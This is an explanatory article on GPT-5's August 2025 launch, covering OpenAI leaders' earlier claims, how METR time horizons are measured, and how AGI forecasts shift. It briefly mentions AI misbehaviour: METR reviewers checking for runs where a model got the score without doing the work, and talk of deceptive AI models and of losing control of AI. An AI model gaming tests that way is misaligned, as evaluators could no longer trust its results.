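# GPT-5: what OpenAI led people to expect, how the August 2025 launch was received, and what it did to AGI forecasts

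## Model generations, AGI and how timelines are forecast

GPT-5 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text, including computer code, in reply to requests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 7 August 2025. For more than two years beforehand, OpenAI's leaders had presented the model as a large advance and a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual or economically valuable work people do. Many users and commentators found GPT-5 incremental, and some concluded that AGI was further away than they had thought. Whether that conclusion was reasonable depends on how people estimate when AGI will arrive and on what the number in the model's name means.

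### What a new GPT number signalled

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI is a research institute that tests models and estimates their training compute, the total amount of calculation used to build them. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI multiplied training compute by around 100 with each whole number, so GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Users could easily see the improvement from a model that struggled to keep a paragraph coherent to one that wrote working programs.

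So the number came to stand for much more compute and a jump in ability that non-experts could see. OpenAI didn't have to follow this convention, since a model's name is a product decision, and GPT-5 departed from the pattern of large compute increases.

The jumps between model generations are hard to measure. When Epoch AI tried to compare the generations, it found that most tests on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level were close to useless by 2025, because newer models got nearly everything right. Gregory Lewis goes much further. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that calling a model "a big leap" requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth, and that no such scale exists for AI. That seems right, but it leaves room for narrower measures, and forecasters rely heavily on one of them,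 the time horizon.

The link between compute and ability also changed after GPT-4, because companies changed how they train models. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts how a text continues and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Over trillions of words, this produces broad knowledge and fluency, but no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions, partly through examples of good answers. It can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that has to pass a test, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

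Reasoning models came out of this second stage. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and its successor o3 write out their reasoning at length before they answer. As an illustration, Epoch AI describes a model that generates ten pieces of reasoning text for each piece of text in the answer.

Companies had typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Epoch AI estimated that with the new post-training techniques, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. In its rough illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The exact saving varies from test to test, and Epoch warns that it had little data. The advantage was also temporary. By one estimate, companies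 could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would close the hundredfold gap in eight months. After that, further growth would require a larger total budget.

As a result, gains that used to arrive all at once with a new whole-numbered GPT model could now arrive between those releases, in models such as o1 and o3.

### What counts as AGI, and when

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, from its 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it instead as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economic value. By April 2026 the company had published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

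The wording of a definition of AGI can change a forecast by a decade. Two engineers might both expect software to do nearly all desk work as well as people by 2030, and robots to need until 2040 to manage plumbing and nursing. The first counts desk work as "most economically valuable work" and forecasts AGI for 2030. The second thinks the phrase has to include a good share of physical work and forecasts it for 2040. A newspaper could report them as an optimist and a sceptic, even though they agree about what machines will be able to do.

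Partly for this reason, several forecasters have dropped AGI in favour of narrower milestones. One is the full automation of AI research, when AI can do all AI research and development without people. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, uses another that it calls the Automated Coder. With such an AI, a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Neither milestone requires AI to do physical work such as fixing a sink, so a forecaster can expect either one well before AGI.

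Careful forecasters also spread probability over all the years in which the milestone might arrive, with some left over for "never", rather than giving a single year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. People often quote only the median, which doesn't show how widely the probability is spread.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 30% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2032, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Her median is the end of 2032. After a much-awaited model disappoints, she moves 10 percentage points from the first period to the second. This halves her probability of AGI by the end of 2027 but leaves her median unchanged, because the probability she moved still falls by the end of 2032. A headline could accurately report either the halved probability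 or the unchanged median.

The passage of time alone can have a similar effect. Suppose her original 20 points were split evenly between 2026 and 2027. If 2026 passes without AGI, she drops that year's 10 points and rescales the other 90. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2027 falls from 20% to 10 out of 90, or about 11%. Her chance by the end of 2032 becomes 40 out of 90, or about 44%, so her median moves somewhat past that date. All she has learned is that something she thought unlikely did not happen. This effect has to be subtracted from a drop in a near-term probability before the drop can be taken as a sign that a forecaster has changed her mind.

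### The time horizon, step by step

The measure that forecasters used most in 2025 and 2026 is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228. Each task comes with written instructions and an automated function that scores the result (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. A typical task gets around four attempts. METR drops the failures and combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives less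 weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For the 29% of tasks with no valid timing, it uses a time supplied by an expert.

The AI model then attempts the same tasks, with tools for running code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model typically makes six runs per task, and that reviewers then look for runs in which it got the score without doing the work.

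The last step is a curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number α sets how far to the right the curve sits, and β sets how steeply it falls. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and that value of t is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve crosses 80%.

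An invented example makes this concrete. Two models each attempt 20 tasks at each of five lengths, once per task.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 16 minutes | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 64 minutes | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| about 4 hours | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| about 17 hours | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

For model A, the best fit has α = 4.30 and β = 0.717. Dividing α by β gives 6, so the 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The curve crosses 80% at just under 17 minutes.

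Model B does exactly as well as A on the short tasks and better on the long ones. Its 50% horizon is about three hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 14 minutes, which is lower than A's. The curve has only two parameters, so it can fit B's extra successes on long tasks only by becoming flatter overall, which lowers it at the short end too. One of the method's main designers, writing for METR (2026) in January, gave this as a reason not to treat the 80% figure as an independent measurement.

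A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. According to METR, on tasks close to its own horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. METR's tasks come with no project history, so the human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who has known the project for years.

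### How far to trust it

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. It chose problems that a person can start without prior context and a program can score, and reinforcement learning trains models on the same kind of problem. Its original research found that models did worse on messier tasks. Results also vary by field. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The January post put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

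METR has since tried to test a wider range of skills. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on the skills that matter for AI research, some of which depend on judgment. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, even as scores on checkable work kept rising exponentially.

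The error bars are also wide, historically about a factof two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates are this uncertain because there are too few long tasks. METR (2026) introduced an enlarged collection that January, but only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

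The shortage already mattered in 2025, when the best models had horizons of an hour or two. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes drawing large inferences from just 14 tasks, and gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model solved around 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the fitted curve.

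The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR (2026) explained in March that a later correction to the curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian also doubt that equal multiples mean equal progress. They found that nearly all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

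The estimate of how quickly the best models' time horizon doubles is more reliable than the estimate of any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. A systematic error in those timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but the reanalysis did not test for this bias.

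### From a trend to a date

METR originally found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would produce an improvement of 25-fold or more. Epoch AI puts the actual improvement at 36-fold and considers it consistent with the long-run trend. A good part of what felt like a leap was steady progress that the public saw all at once. A model that is exactly on trend will feel like a much smaller advance when it follows a string of intermediate releases, and it can disappoint people who were waiting for another leap.

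To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster picks a horizon that seems long enough for the milestone and counts the doublings needed to reach it. Going from one hour to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes a little over seven doublings. That is more than four years if each doubling takes seven months, but about two and a half years if each takes four. Modest disagreements about recent speed therefore lead to large disagreements about dates, and recent speed is hard to measure precisely. Using only models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with its new ones.

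Few forecasters simply extrapolate the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes forecasting in January 2026 the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median at 24 because progress might have sped up, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Forecasts of AGI need further judgments, above all about whether the doublings will get faster. METR noted that in the AI Futures Project's model, the setting that governs this can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

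Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also reasons from doubling times. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published two weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. The website Metaculus instead lets anyone post a probability for a question with written criteria and pools the answers into one forecast. Its AGI dates therefore reflect many people's methods, including some that don't use doubling times.

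## How GPT-5 came to stand for the next large advance, 2023 to spring 2025

The public's expectations of GPT-5 came from memories of how much GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved on earlier models, and from two years of remarks by OpenAI's leaders, most of them made off the cuff in interviews. They did not come from these forecasting methods, none of which uses a model's name as an input. The remarks include one fairly specific prediction of how good GPT-5 would be, and another that was more confident but vaguer. Most of the rest were about future models in general, and journalists and commentators later applied them to GPT-5.

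### 2023: a model OpenAI had not started

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first denied that GPT-5 was under way. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. An early version included the claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman told an audience at MIT on 13 April, as Gizmodo reported. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he told a US Senate hearing in May that OpenAI had no plans to start training it within six months. In June he said in India that the company was "nowhere close" and was still looking for the ideas it thought the model would need.

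Speaking about models in general, Altman also told the MIT audience that he thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways", according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). Until then, each new whole-number GPT had come from a much bigger training run, so this was an early hint that GPT-5 might not. It was a weak hint, because OpenAI went on to build another giant model.

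On 13 November 2023, about six months after the Senate hearing, the Financial Times published an interview in which Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) summarizes the interview. Altman expected the model to be more advanced than GPT-4 and to need more training data, but said it was technically hard to predict how it would be better. He gave no release date. He distinguished GPT-5 from AGI, saying that large models were "one of the core pieces" of AGI, with "a lot of other pieces on top".

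In a joint interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman said that many people would have taken GPT-4 or GPT-5 for AGI ten years earlier, and that they now saw a "nice little chatbot". He was talking about how people's standards move, and he put GPT-4 in the same sentence, though the remark can sound like a hint that GPT-5 would come close to AGI when quoted alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* also quotes Murati on whether GPT-5 would stop inventing facts: "It's unknown, it's research."

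### 2024: "kind of sucks" and "the dumbest model"

Altman's best-known remarks about GPT-4 come from two appearances in spring 2024. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him which of its capabilities impressed him most, and Altman answered, "I think it kind of sucks." The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* shows that the rest of the exchange was milder. Altman called GPT-4 "an amazing thing" that fell short of where OpenAI needed to get to. He said people had marvelled at GPT-3 too, and it now looked "unimaginably horrible". He expected "the delta between 5 and 4" to match the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3, a prediction that gives critics of GPT-5 their best evidence.

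That is a claim about GPT-5 itself, and users could tell how large an improvement it implied because they remembered the earlier jump. But Altman phrased it as an expectation and promised very little else. He said he didn't know when GPT-5 would come out. OpenAI would release "an amazing new model this year", but he didn't know what it would be called, and the company had many other things to release before anything like GPT-5. He said GPT-5 might be "the pivotal moment", but that he didn't know.

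In the same interview, Fridman said that from the outside, progress looked like a series of leaps. Altman took this as a sign that OpenAI was getting something wrong, since it did not want "shock updates to the world", and he wondered about "releasing GPT-5 in a different way". Spreading the improvement over several releases could make GPT-5 feel like a small step even if Altman's prediction came true.

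In April Altman spoke to students at Stanford, where the host said that OpenAI had burned $520 million the year before and asked whether this worried him. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), Altman replied that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4 was "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". He was defending OpenAI's habit of releasing imperfect products early so that society could adjust to them. Taken literally, his remark about GPT-4 meant that every later model, not just GPT-5, would beat it "by a lot".

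When the host asked about GPT-5 directly, Altman was bolder. He said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that it would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4, that GPT-6 could be a lot smarter again, and that OpenAI was not near the top of the curve. His certainty presumably came from experience with scale. He told the students that OpenAI had known from early on that its models improved with scale, but not how predictably they would. However, the predictable improvement is in how well a model predicts text, and nobody has an equally reliable formula for how much smarter the model will seem to users.

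Altman said he had "given up on trying to give the AGI timeline". People wanted to know when their lives would change, and he thought the usual definitions of AGI were too loose for a date to tell them that. He could imagine AI with PhD-level ability in any field having no detectable effect on global economic growth for years. He did predict "dramatically more capable systems every year", referring to a whole series of models.

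Two remarks from that May are even vaguer. Altman told another MIT audience that he wanted "GPT-5 or 6 or whatever" to be the best reasoning engine possible, according to MIT News. He was describing an aim and didn't tie it to a particular model. Windows Central reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, thought current systems would look "laughably bad" within "the next couple of 12 months", which could mean one year or two. He was talking about AI systems in general.

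### The whale and the PhD

Two other statements from 2024 are easy to mistake for claims about GPT-5. On 21 May, at Microsoft's Build conference for developers, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, illustrated the growth of AI with a great white shark, an orca and a whale. The animals represented supercomputers, not GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to the transcript of a video by the commentator Wes Roth, *Microsoft BOMBSHELL Announcements* (2024). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the shark and GPT-4 on the orca, which was three times as big. The whale, five times as big as the orca, was a machine that Microsoft had just deployed.

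By that reckoning, the whale was 15 times the size of the shark, but OpenAI's training compute had grown around a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. So the animals' sizes are a poor guide even to the compute used to train the models, and they don't measure ability.

Scott said the industry was nowhere near diminishing returns from extra compute, and that the machine was "hard at work right now" on the next set of capabilities. Altman joined him on stage and said models would keep getting smarter "generally across the board". Neither named GPT-5 in the exchange. Although Roth remarks in the video that the speakers avoid numbers, he put "Sam Altman on GPT-5" in its title. OpenAI released its next much larger model, GPT-4.5, nine months later.

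Murati's comparison of AI models with school and university students changed more as people repeated it. At Dartmouth's engineering school on 8 June 2024, she said that GPT-3 had perhaps the intelligence of a toddler and GPT-4 that of a smart high-schooler, and that AI would reach PhD level "for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When the interviewer pressed her for a date, she answered, "A year and a half, let's say," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. She did not name GPT-5 in any of these remarks, and Golec (2024) does not name it in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, an account written for the school.

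Twelve days later a clip of the talk appeared on X with a caption saying that "the next gen, to be released in a year and a half" would be PhD-level. Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*, then wrote that Murati had described the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and inferred that GPT-5 might not come out until late 2025 or early 2026. It was reasonable to think she meant GPT-5, since she had just discussed GPT-3 and GPT-4 in sequence. Larsen also reported her caveat that existing systems were at human level on some tasks but not on many others. But Murati had offered a rough guess about when some AI would do some tasks at PhD level, and the headline presented it as a fact about GPT-5.

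### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

While these remarks circulated, OpenAI was struggling to build GPT-5. According to the technology news site The Information, OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2024 on a model that it called Orion internally and intended to release as GPT-5, but Orion was not good enough. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts a December report in the Wall Street Journal that GPT-5 was late because the scale of the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025.

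GPT-4.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-4o, in every language of a multilingual test. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud company Box, told Axios that it was about 20% better than GPT-4o at certain tasks, such as extracting information from large sets of data. But OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and 15 times as much for output. Altman introduced it as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". In April OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July, less than five months after releasing it.

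Part of the trouble was competition from OpenAI's own reasoning models, which had improved through post-training instead of a much larger pretraining run. Altman had also hinted at this route in March 2024, when he told Fridman that he expected "a new paradigm" for slower thinking, in which a model would use more compute on harder problems. That is a fair description of o1, which OpenAI announced six months later. Its successor o3, which OpenAI unveiled in December, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and a more powerful version scored 87.5%. Those figures come from AIwire's *OpenAI Sets Ambitious Course Toward Superintelligence* (2025), an article prompted by Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

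So the model with the big training run was a letdown, and the big gains came from OpenAI's "o" series. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that OpenAI should probably have called o1 GPT-5. With hindsight that looks right, because o1 was dramatically better than its predecessors when it was released, and later improvements could have been numbered as smaller updates.

### The February 2025 plan

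In mid-February, about two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's range of products had become complicated. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he added, referring to the menu from which ChatGPT users chose a model. Under his plan, GPT-5 would be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", and OpenAI would no longer release o3 by itself. Understanding AI interprets this to mean that OpenAI needed to release something called GPT-5 but had nothing that could meet the expectations around the name, so it used the name for "a reboot of ChatGPT as a product".

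A system that combines existing models can't do much for people who already choose well among them. A subscriber who sends hard problems to a reasoning model and quick questions to a fast one would get the same answers if the system made the same choices, and worse answers whenever it chose badly. Someone who has never opened the model menu could gain a lot, because the system would give him a reasoning model he had never thought to ask for. GPT-4 had been a clear improvement on GPT-3 for both kinds of user, because the underlying model was better at nearly everything.

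OpenAI had also already released Orion, the much larger model that was its candidate for a jump of the old kind. Orion's scale had strained the company's computing capacity, so OpenAI was unlikely to train a still larger model within months. A big advance was still possible, because the phrase "a lot of our technology" left room for newly trained models inside the system. That August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) did describe a fast model and a reasoning model, with a router to choose between them. But any large gain would now have to come mainly from better post-training, and the public had been seeing gains of that sort since o1.

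In February people had seen o3's scores but could not yet use the full model, so a GPT-5 that included o3 would have been most people's first chance to try it. In April Altman announced a further delay to GPT-5, and OpenAI released o3 separately after all, along with a smaller reasoning model called o4-mini. Customers got a strong model months earlier than they otherwise would have, but GPT-5 would now have to beat o3 to impress them, whereas including o3 would have been enough under the original plan.

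Someone who put all this together in spring 2025 could have predicted a useful and fairly modest GPT-5, but few outsiders seem to have done so. This was probably in part because Altman had presented the change as a way to tidy up the model menu, and had not taken back his prediction about the jump from GPT-4. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he tried to temper expectations that January, but he was answering rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. The label "GPT-4.5" probably also kept expectations for GPT-5 high, because it let people treat Orion as a half-step and keep waiting for the full one. Orion had in fact been OpenAI's attempt at the full step before the company renamed it.

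The number alone would have raised expectations for GPT-5, but Altman had also told people how large the jump would be, and his looser remarks kept circulating long after the plan had changed. In July 2025, Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* still quoted "kind of sucks" and "the dumbest model" in a preview of GPT-5, linking them to it with the word "presumably". A week after the launch, Understanding AI gave too little weight to what Altman had said when it blamed the disappointment on how consequential GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been, and not on anything in particular that OpenAI did to hype the new model.

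## What OpenAI's leaders said in the months before the launch

On 2 June 2025 Altman came close to repeating his prediction that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. He told the Snowflake Summit, a data company's conference in San Francisco, that models over the next year or two would be "quite breathtaking". He said businesses would be able to do things that had been impossible with the previous generation, as had happened with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Altman doesn't name GPT-5 in the long extracts that Evans (2025) prints in *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, but it was the next big model that OpenAI had announced, so listeners had good reason to think of it.

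### AGI and the smooth exponential

Altman told the same audience that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter". He said that people define the term differently, and that even the same person often gives different definitions. He thought that most people in 2020, just before GPT-3 came out, would have called the ChatGPT of 2025 AGI "for sure". He considered whether the world declared AGI in 2025, 2026 or 2028 "way less important" than the "shockingly smooth, exponential arc" of progress. He expected the pace of the past five years to continue for at least five more.

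He did say he would accept a system as AGI if it could discover new science by itself, or if it were such a good tool that the world's rate of scientific discovery quadrupled "or something like that". The second condition is far harder to meet because it would require laboratories everywhere to speed up, whereas one new theorem might satisfy the first.

His prediction for 2026 was much smaller. He said he would "bet" that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would start to help people discover new knowledge "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways". BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) quotes these qualifications, but its headline and opening sentence omit them.

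Anyone who accepted Altman's June 2025 description of AI progress as a smooth curve should have expected GPT-5 to be a moderate step beyond o3 and a large one beyond GPT-4, which was more than two years old. But Altman also said that models had passed "a real inflection point" in usability over the past year, and that he expected "another big step change" over the next year.

These statements can fit together, because steady gains in reliability can make a tool suddenly useful. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Altman said OpenAI's corporate customers had told him that the technology now worked much more reliably. But a prediction of both smooth progress and step changes is hard to prove wrong, because it fits either a modest release or an impressive one.

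### The Theo Von interview

On 23 July the comedian Theo Von released an interview with Altman on his podcast, *This Past Weekend*. Many news reports confused Altman's remarks about GPT-5 with his remarks about AI in general. The transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025) is machine-generated and has no speaker labels, but it is usually clear from context who is talking.

The best-known passage is about GPT-5. Von asked Altman to name a fear he had about AI. Altman said he had been testing the new model that morning when someone emailed him a question he didn't quite understand. He gave it to GPT-5, which "answered it perfectly". He sat back and thought the moment had arrived. He "felt like useless relative to the AI", because he thought he should have been able to answer the question himself. He said he "got over it quickly" and moved on to the next thing.

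This is weak evidence of how good GPT-5 was, because Altman did not say what the question was, so nobody else can judge how hard it was or whether o3 would have answered it just as well. His story is also a rather mild answer to Von's question. *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, a commentary posted on the website LessWrong, notes that Altman's only other answer was the effect of heavy use on people's mental health, and criticizes him for having nothing to add about humans losing control of AI.

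The other remarks that journalists attached to GPT-5 came from different parts of the conversation.

| What Altman said | What Von had raised | What Altman was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| The last few months "have felt very fast" | Whether AI was moving too fast for him | AI development in general |
| Scientists on the Manhattan Project asked themselves "what have we done?" | Deceptive AI models, and AIs that develop their own languages | How people who work on AI feel |
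| "There are no adults in the room" | Altman's optimism despite not knowing where AI was heading | Nobody's ability to foresee the future |
| "I'm really nervous about that" | A government database on Americans | Governments taking surveillance too far |

Altman compared people working on AI with the Manhattan Project scientists watching the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He then offered the transistor as a "less dramatic example" of a discovery that changed the world. He did not mention GPT-5 in either comparison.

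TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* reported instead that Altman had looked at GPT-5 during testing and compared it to the Manhattan Project. It also said the testing sessions had made him nervous, though he had been talking about government surveillance. NDTV's *I Feel Useless* reported the same comparison and added a reference to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Altman never mentions in the transcript. Windows Central's headline joined separate remarks into one quotation containing the words "the Manhattan Project feels very fast". The American Bazaar printed a sentence about people living the way AI tells them to, which is not in the transcript.

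TechRadar's article and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 actually scares him* both embed the same Reddit post, whose title combines the remarks and adds "While testing GPT5 I got scared". That post may have started the confusion. Altman is slightly to blame, because he answered Von's question about his fears with a story about GPT-5. But he did not say that the model scared him, and anyone who saw only the headlines would have expected something much more alarming than he described.

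None of these reports quotes Altman's boldest claim about the model. When Von wondered whether people would end up working for the smartest thing in the room, Altman replied that GPT-5 "is smarter than us in almost every way". He meant this as reassurance, adding "And yet, here we are" and explaining that people can do, and care about, things that AI doesn't. Taken literally, though, the claim would almost make GPT-5 AGI under one of OpenAI's own definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Two weeks later, Altman told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI.

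Von also asked what the AI companies were racing towards. Altman said he had no finish line in mind, but that it would feel like a new era when OpenAI would rather give its research computers to an AI researcher than to its human team. This is close to the milestones that forecasters use in place of AGI, such as the full automation of AI research. It is also much easier to recognise than "smarter than us", because a company can tell which it would choose. Altman did not suggest that OpenAI had reached that point with GPT-5.

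### What testers told reporters

Meanwhile, people who had used GPT-5 were giving journalists a more measured account, which at first was simply favourable. Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 could be OpenAI’s most powerful model yet* cited a report in The Information that one tester considered the model a significant step forward.

*OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a later report by The Information that staff departures and technical problems had held OpenAI back. One of The Information's sources said that GPT-5's improvement would not be comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary, The Information also gave one technical reason for the trouble with Orion, the model OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, which was that changes to pretraining that had worked on smaller models did not work as well on larger ones.

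On 6 August, the day before the launch, Reuters' *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* (2025) cited two early testers who were impressed by GPT-5's ability to write code and solve science and mathematics problems, but thought the leap from GPT-4 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both testers had signed non-disclosure agreements and spoke anonymously. The Information's sources were also anonymous, so some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

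These accounts are consistent, since a model can be a significant step forward and still be a smaller one than its predecessor was. They also make the same comparison Altman made in March 2024, when he told Lex Fridman that he expected the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to match the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Reuters report gave readers a direct reason to doubt that prediction the day before the launch.

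The testers were right by a small margin on METR's time horizon. Epoch AI later put the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 25-fold (about 4.6 doublings), compared with 36-fold (about 5.2 doublings) from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the one before GPT-4, so the pace was about the same. Altman's prediction therefore held up much better on this measure than it did with users, many of whom had already seen part of the improvement in o1 and o3.

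### The briefing, the Death Star and the livestream

Altman told journalists at a briefing on 6 August that "GPT-5 really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). He called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI" but, as Albergotti reported, quickly added that it was not AGI.

Windows Central quotes Altman as saying that GPT-5 was "clearly" generally intelligent, but that by most people's definition of AGI it was still missing "something quite important, or many things quite important". His example was continuous learning. Training fixes a model's internal numbers before release, so GPT-5 would not go on learning from what it came across in use. The same version may repeat a mistake for every user who asks, whereas a new employee can learn from one within days. Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level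 with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) reports that Altman considered the ability to learn and improve independently a likely key component of AGI.

A journalist also asked Altman whether scaling laws still held, meaning whether models still improved predictably as companies trained them with more data and computing power. "Absolutely", Altman said, and he expected "order-of-magnitude" improvements from better models, better data and an "eyewatering amount of compute". Goldman presents GPT-5 as the latest product of this kind of scaling, after GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. That is misleading, because OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Altman could have been right about scaling in general, but GPT-5 was not much of a test of it. After the launch, he said OpenAI had better models that it lacked the capacity to offer (Fortune, 2025).

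The briefing did not convince Krietzberg (2025), who wrote in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that the model looked more like an incremental update than a breakthrough, and quoted a researcher who called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". Altman had hinted that OpenAI was "discovering new paradigms", but Krietzberg could not tell whether GPT-5 contained any of them.

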